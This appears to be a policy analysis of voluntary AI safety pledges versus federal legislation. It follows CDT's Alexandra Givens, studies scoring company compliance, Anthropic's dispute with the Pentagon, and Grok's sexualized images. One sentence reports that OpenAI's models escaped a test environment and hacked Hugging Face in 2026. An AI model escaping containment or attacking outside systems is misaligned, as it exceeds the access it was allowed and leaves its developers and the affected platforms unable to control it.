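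In practice, a company that breaks its promise risks its reputation and the anger of the president and its rivals. Rivals are well placed to understand a technical failure and have a commercial reason to expose it. But they cannot see inside one another's systems, and each may hesitate to demand a strict standard that it would also have to meet. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deceptive, as lawyers argued about the 2023 promises. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and Duball notes that he left out the commission.

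Trump also justified relying on the companies by saying that the models are complex and that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" them. Givens makes a similar observation about outsiders but sees it as a reason to have a law.

Two Washington think tanks published opposing assessments in October. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, described a path toward a self-regulatory standard and called the framework "in many ways a positive step," though it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), from Brookings, objected that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Both are responding to the industry's freedom to set its own standards, which Londono values and Tom Wheeler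 opposes because it lets the industry decide how closely it is watched.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, defended the Joint Commitment as better than an international agreement that he did not expect to happen. That is a fair point against people who would wait for a treaty, but it does not address Givens's case, which rests on laws that Congress could pass by itself.

### Givens and the Joint Commitment

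Givens spoke about AI policy on a panel that Hendrix hosted about five weeks after the signing. Her opening answer included her complaint about idle lawmakers but did not mention the Joint Commitment or the June order. The complaint suggests she did not think the two measures had done Congress's job, but she was criticizing lawmakers, and both measures came from the president, so it is not a verdict on either.

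Her 2023 statement is a better guide to how the Joint Commitment compares with what she wanted, though the comparison is an inference, not her own judgment. An outside auditor goes beyond the self-certification she warned against, and the requirement to monitor models in use as well as in training is close to her demand for repeated assessment. But the auditor reports to the company's board, while Givens wanted people outside the company to see the results. The four layers also center on security and loss of control, whereas in 2023 the companies promised to test for bias and discrimination, the harms she had raised with Harris.

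### Did the pledges delay federal law?

The official language about legislation has weakened since 2023. The signatories of the Joint Commitment agreed only that it could make sense in the future to write its measures into law or regulation. In federal policy, one set of promises has led to another, with a binding measure in between that lasted about fifteen months.

This is consistent with pledges taking the place of law, but other causes could have produced the same result. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, Duball reports, and Congress is at an impasse. Johnson said the House's earlier legislative proposals had stalled because advancing technology had "rendered obsolete" much of that work and consensus was "elusive." He did not say that the companies' promises had made a law unnecessary. Worry about China led to a shorter review period in the June order and could also slow legislation.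 The Joint Commitment came more than three years after the first promises, so it cannot explain the earlier delay.

Showing that the pledges caused the delay would require knowing what Congress would have done without them. It would help to find lawmakers who dropped a bill because of the companies' promises, or lobbyists who persuaded them to. California makes the claim harder to support, because the state passed a law even though many of the same companies had made the same promises. Part of that law's content came from the companies' own frameworks.

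Not all of the companies resist regulation now. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five developers. Anthropic wants a new agency with the power to test frontier models and block dangerous releases. It also proposes assigning assessors to companies at random, so that developers cannot choose friendly auditors. OpenAI wants every state AI law to require independent audits. Google proposes an industry-funded body under government supervision, and developers would self-certify to it before releasing a much more capable model. Meta rejects review before release and does not mention outside audits in its statement, although it agreed to them in the Joint Commitment.

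These positions make it hard to treat voluntary promises as just an industry tactic for avoiding law. They also show how much would depend on the law's details. Google would add annual outside audits, but at first these would check whether a company had followed its own stated process. If Congress enacted that, developers could still largely certify themselves against their own standards, which is the kind of law Givens warned the Senate about in 2023.

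## Whether companies keep their promises, and what CDT says of their conduct

A pledge that nobody enforces may still work if companies keep it. In the most detailed test so far, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. Fifteen companies joined that year, and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers thank CDT's Miranda Bogen, among others, for discussing the subject with them.

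### How the researchers scored the promises

The White House text does not specify what a company must do to fulfill a promise, so the researchers turned passages from the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven for each commitment. For the promise to protect model weights, the three indicators are whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it limits access to staff who need it, and whether it has a program to detect insider threats.

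They then gathered what each company had published by December 31, 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and nothing if the documents were inadequate or the researchers found none. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent and settled the rest with their co-authors.

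The researchers blame much of that disagreement on the wording of the commitments. If two people who have studied the text differ on a quarter of the cases, a company can probably find a reading under which it has complied. The researchers were lenient where the text was vaguest. They gave Meta its point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organizations, even though, as they note, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

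### What they found

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something before the scoring, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better.

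Inflection is an exception, since it was one of the first seven companies to sign but scored only 37 percent, level with the weakest of the September group. The other six averaged 74 percent, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies that build the most capable models. A company's score may therefore depend less on when it signed than on what kind of company it is.

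| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks for sound and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models, and many got the points anyway |
| Public reports on new models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Two got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Two got credit for sharing non-public information with the government |
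| Red-teaming | 35% | Two covered every risk area in the text |
| Help with society's problems | 35% | None got credit for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | Ten scored zero |

The paper has two average scores for protecting model weights, 17 percent in the abstract and 23 percent in the results. They differ because Palantir is one of eleven companies with no points in the abstract's version but has full marks in the detailed table. The paper's overall average of 53 percent matches the detailed table. Protecting weights is the lowest-scoring promise with either average.

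Some of those zeros mean little, because several signatories build few models of their own and have few weights to protect. These zeros lower the average, while the easy points for watermarks inflate it, so 53 percent doesn't mean that companies kept about half their promises.

### Silence and inaction

A company can score zero because it did nothing or because it did the work without publishing evidence. Apart from the promise to report on new models, the companies never agreed to publish evidence. They also have good reason to be discreet about how they protect model weights, since a detailed account could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company disclosed something under each of the three indicators for weights.

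This makes the study weak evidence that companies broke their promises, but better evidence for Givens's complaint about information asymmetry. Four researchers went through hundreds of documents and still could not tell whether ten of the companies protect their model weights, and a small business owner choosing a hiring tool has far less time and expertise.

The promise to report on new models is different, because a company's silence does count against it. Every signatory described what its model could do, which the researchers attributed to market forces, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got credit for reporting safety evaluations. OpenAI, the top scorer, got no points for reporting its model's limitations or suitable uses. Customers could therefore learn about every model's capabilities but see safety test results for only a few, which is close to what Givens had told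 the Senate. However, the researchers scored each company's flagship model, and some of those models may not have been powerful enough for the promise to cover them.

Several companies had also graded themselves. Meta claimed it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits. The researchers gave no credit for that because they required sharing beyond what a company tells the public. Salesforce cited its program that rewards people for finding security flaws but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems. Givens had warned senators about self-certification, and these are mild examples of how it can go wrong.

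None of this proves that only a law would help. The researchers recommend more precise promises, suited to each company's role, and a public report from each signatory six months after signing. A company could do that voluntarily, and Anthropic already has a web page that matches its promises with what it has done. According to its *January U.S. Newsletter* (2026), CDT published a report with Brookings on the Hiroshima AI Process, under which companies voluntarily describe how they reduce risks. The report covers who reads these disclosures, what those readers want to know and why a company should take part.

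The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because the researchers did not measure what the companies were doing before they signed. It ends in 2024, before AI agents began causing serious incidents. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, outsiders again had to ask the developer for the facts. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who wanted OpenAI to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident.

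### Promises that companies can rewrite

More disclosure would help less with company safety frameworks, because many of them make few definite promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The frameworks scored low, though the researchers say this may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power.

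Stelling and colleagues are more troubled by vagueness. Readers of the frameworks struggle to predict what a company will decide, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or tell whether it has kept its commitments. They also note that new laws increasingly rely on these documents. If a law requires a company to follow its own framework, as California's does, a vague framework leaves the company's legal duty unclear.

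A company can also replace a definite promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it gave up its unilateral pledge on risk, citing less careful competitors. Readers could see the change because Anthropic publishes its policy. But an auditor who compared the company's later conduct with the new policy would not detect a breach of the old promise, because this kind of audit only catches companies that break their current rules.

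Anthropic's explanation was about competition over safety, while CDT's January 2026 paper, "Risky Business," is about competition for revenue. It warns that a company that depends on advertising has an incentive to keep people using its product and to collect more data about them. The paper is about privacy and product design, but the same pressure could make any voluntary promise more expensive to keep.

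### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Givens told Hendrix in November 2026 that Americans had a "lack of trust in the companies," without singling one out. Her most specific position on a particular company was her defense of Anthropic in March 2026.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes" and argued that a vendor should not insert itself into the chain of command. When Amodei would not agree, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that purports to stop anyone from using its tools in Defense Department work. Amodei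 replied that the action was not "legally sound" and that Anthropic would challenge it in court.

On March 5, Givens and 34 others, including retired admirals and a former CIA director, signed a letter to the leaders of the congressional armed services committees. The wording is therefore not hers alone. The letter, in Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026), described the designation as a misuse of a power meant for foreign adversaries. The signers supported Anthropic's two limits but did not want the company to have final authority over them. They wrote that defining and enforcing such limits "should be the responsibility of Congress," and asked for a statute that would set the limits and provide for oversight and accountability.

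Givens applies this standard to law, and she held to it even for a voluntary restriction she agreed with. It also answers an objection to Anthropic's conduct raised by a commentary in Tech Policy Press, which calls such contract terms "reverse regulation" because a private company is setting conditions for the government. The commentary urges caution when the subject is privacy or national security. If Congress set the limits, neither the company nor the Pentagon would decide them alone. However, the letter did not call for any check on whether Anthropic observes its own limits, which the public cannot see on a classified network.

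CDT went further on March 16, when it and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked a federal appeals court to let them support Anthropic. The brief in ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) explains why a contract that allows every lawful use would give people little protection:

1. Government agencies buy large amounts of personal data from commercial brokers, and no statute stops them from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.
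2. AI can combine this data to reconstruct a person's movements, web browsing, medical conditions and political leanings, and it can do so for a great many people at once.
3. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of phone location records, but the Defense Intelligence Agency reads that decision narrowly and does not apply it to purchases.
4. Officials have sometimes stretched the law in secret. The National Security Agency collected records of nearly every American phone call for almost a decade by treating them all as "relevant" to investigations.
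5. People can rarely challenge such surveillance in court, because they cannot prove that it affected them or because the government invokes state secrets.

The groups concluded that Anthropic was "right to insist on guardrails." Samir Jain, CDT's vice president of policy, said that companies like Anthropic were "well within their rights to push back." The groups wanted the court to suspend the designation. Both also support the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from using purchases to get around the warrant requirement.

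ACLU and CDT qualified their praise in a footnote. They cited reporting that Anthropic had not objected to the use of its tools on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include Americans' messages, and wrote that this raises "important questions" about the limits the company had set. Anthropic had defined its own promise, as developers do in their safety frameworks.

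Anthropic gave CDT at least $10,000 in 2024, so CDT's support for the company deserves some scrutiny. The groups told the court that no outsider had paid for the brief. They also listed surveillance cases going back to 2013, before Anthropic existed, so a longstanding interest in the subject is a more likely reason for the support than the donation.

The brief complicates the argument for binding rules. Givens usually presents law as the remedy for weak promises, but in this case the law was weak and a company's voluntary limit was stricter. The government, which would have to enforce any law, was also the customer that wanted the limit removed. CDT calls for a better statute, but its own account of how officials have stretched existing statutes suggests that the wording of a statute would not be enough.

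### Grok's sexualized images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualized images of women and children and post them on X, his social network. In a sample taken between December 25 and January 1, AI Forensics (2026) found that about half of the images Grok generated on X showed people in minimal clothing.

Musk responded on January 3 that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, according to an expert comment published by the University of Oxford (2026). The next day, X said it would remove unlawful material and permanently suspend the accounts responsible. Both statements put the responsibility on users. By mid-January, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10 percent, which suggests that X had added some safeguards,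 but Grok could still produce sexualized images of individuals on January 20.

Jain questioned the comparison with uploading. In CyberScoop's *Elon Musk is playing with fire*, he explained that Section 230, the law that generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, applies to content that someone else created. Grok had at least helped to create these images, so there was "a good argument" that the protection might not apply. He was less confident about the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law against sharing intimate images without consent. Its definition of an intimate image covers nudity but may not cover a person in a bikini. Its criminal penalties apply to people who generate and share the images, and platforms' duty to remove them within 48 hours did not take effect until May 2026.

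He also doubted whether the Trump administration would be committed to enforcing the law against Musk. His colleague Kate Ruane told Ars Technica that "laws are only as good as their enforcement," and CDT's newsletter reprinted the quotation.

CDT's staff were thus judging X and xAI by existing law, not by a voluntary promise. xAI had not signed the 2023 White House commitments. The staff's comments concern what happens after a product has hurt someone, while the assessments Givens asked the Senate to require would come earlier. Under her proposal, xAI would have had to consider whether people would use an image generator to undress strangers, and record what it had done to prevent that.

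Givens addressed enforcement in January 2026 in testimony to the House Committee on Education and the Workforce. Her 2023 Senate statement had not named an agency to enforce the law she wanted. In the 2026 testimony, according to CDT, she stressed the need for functioning agencies to issue guidance and enforce the laws. Her examples included the Federal Trade Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles discrimination in hiring.
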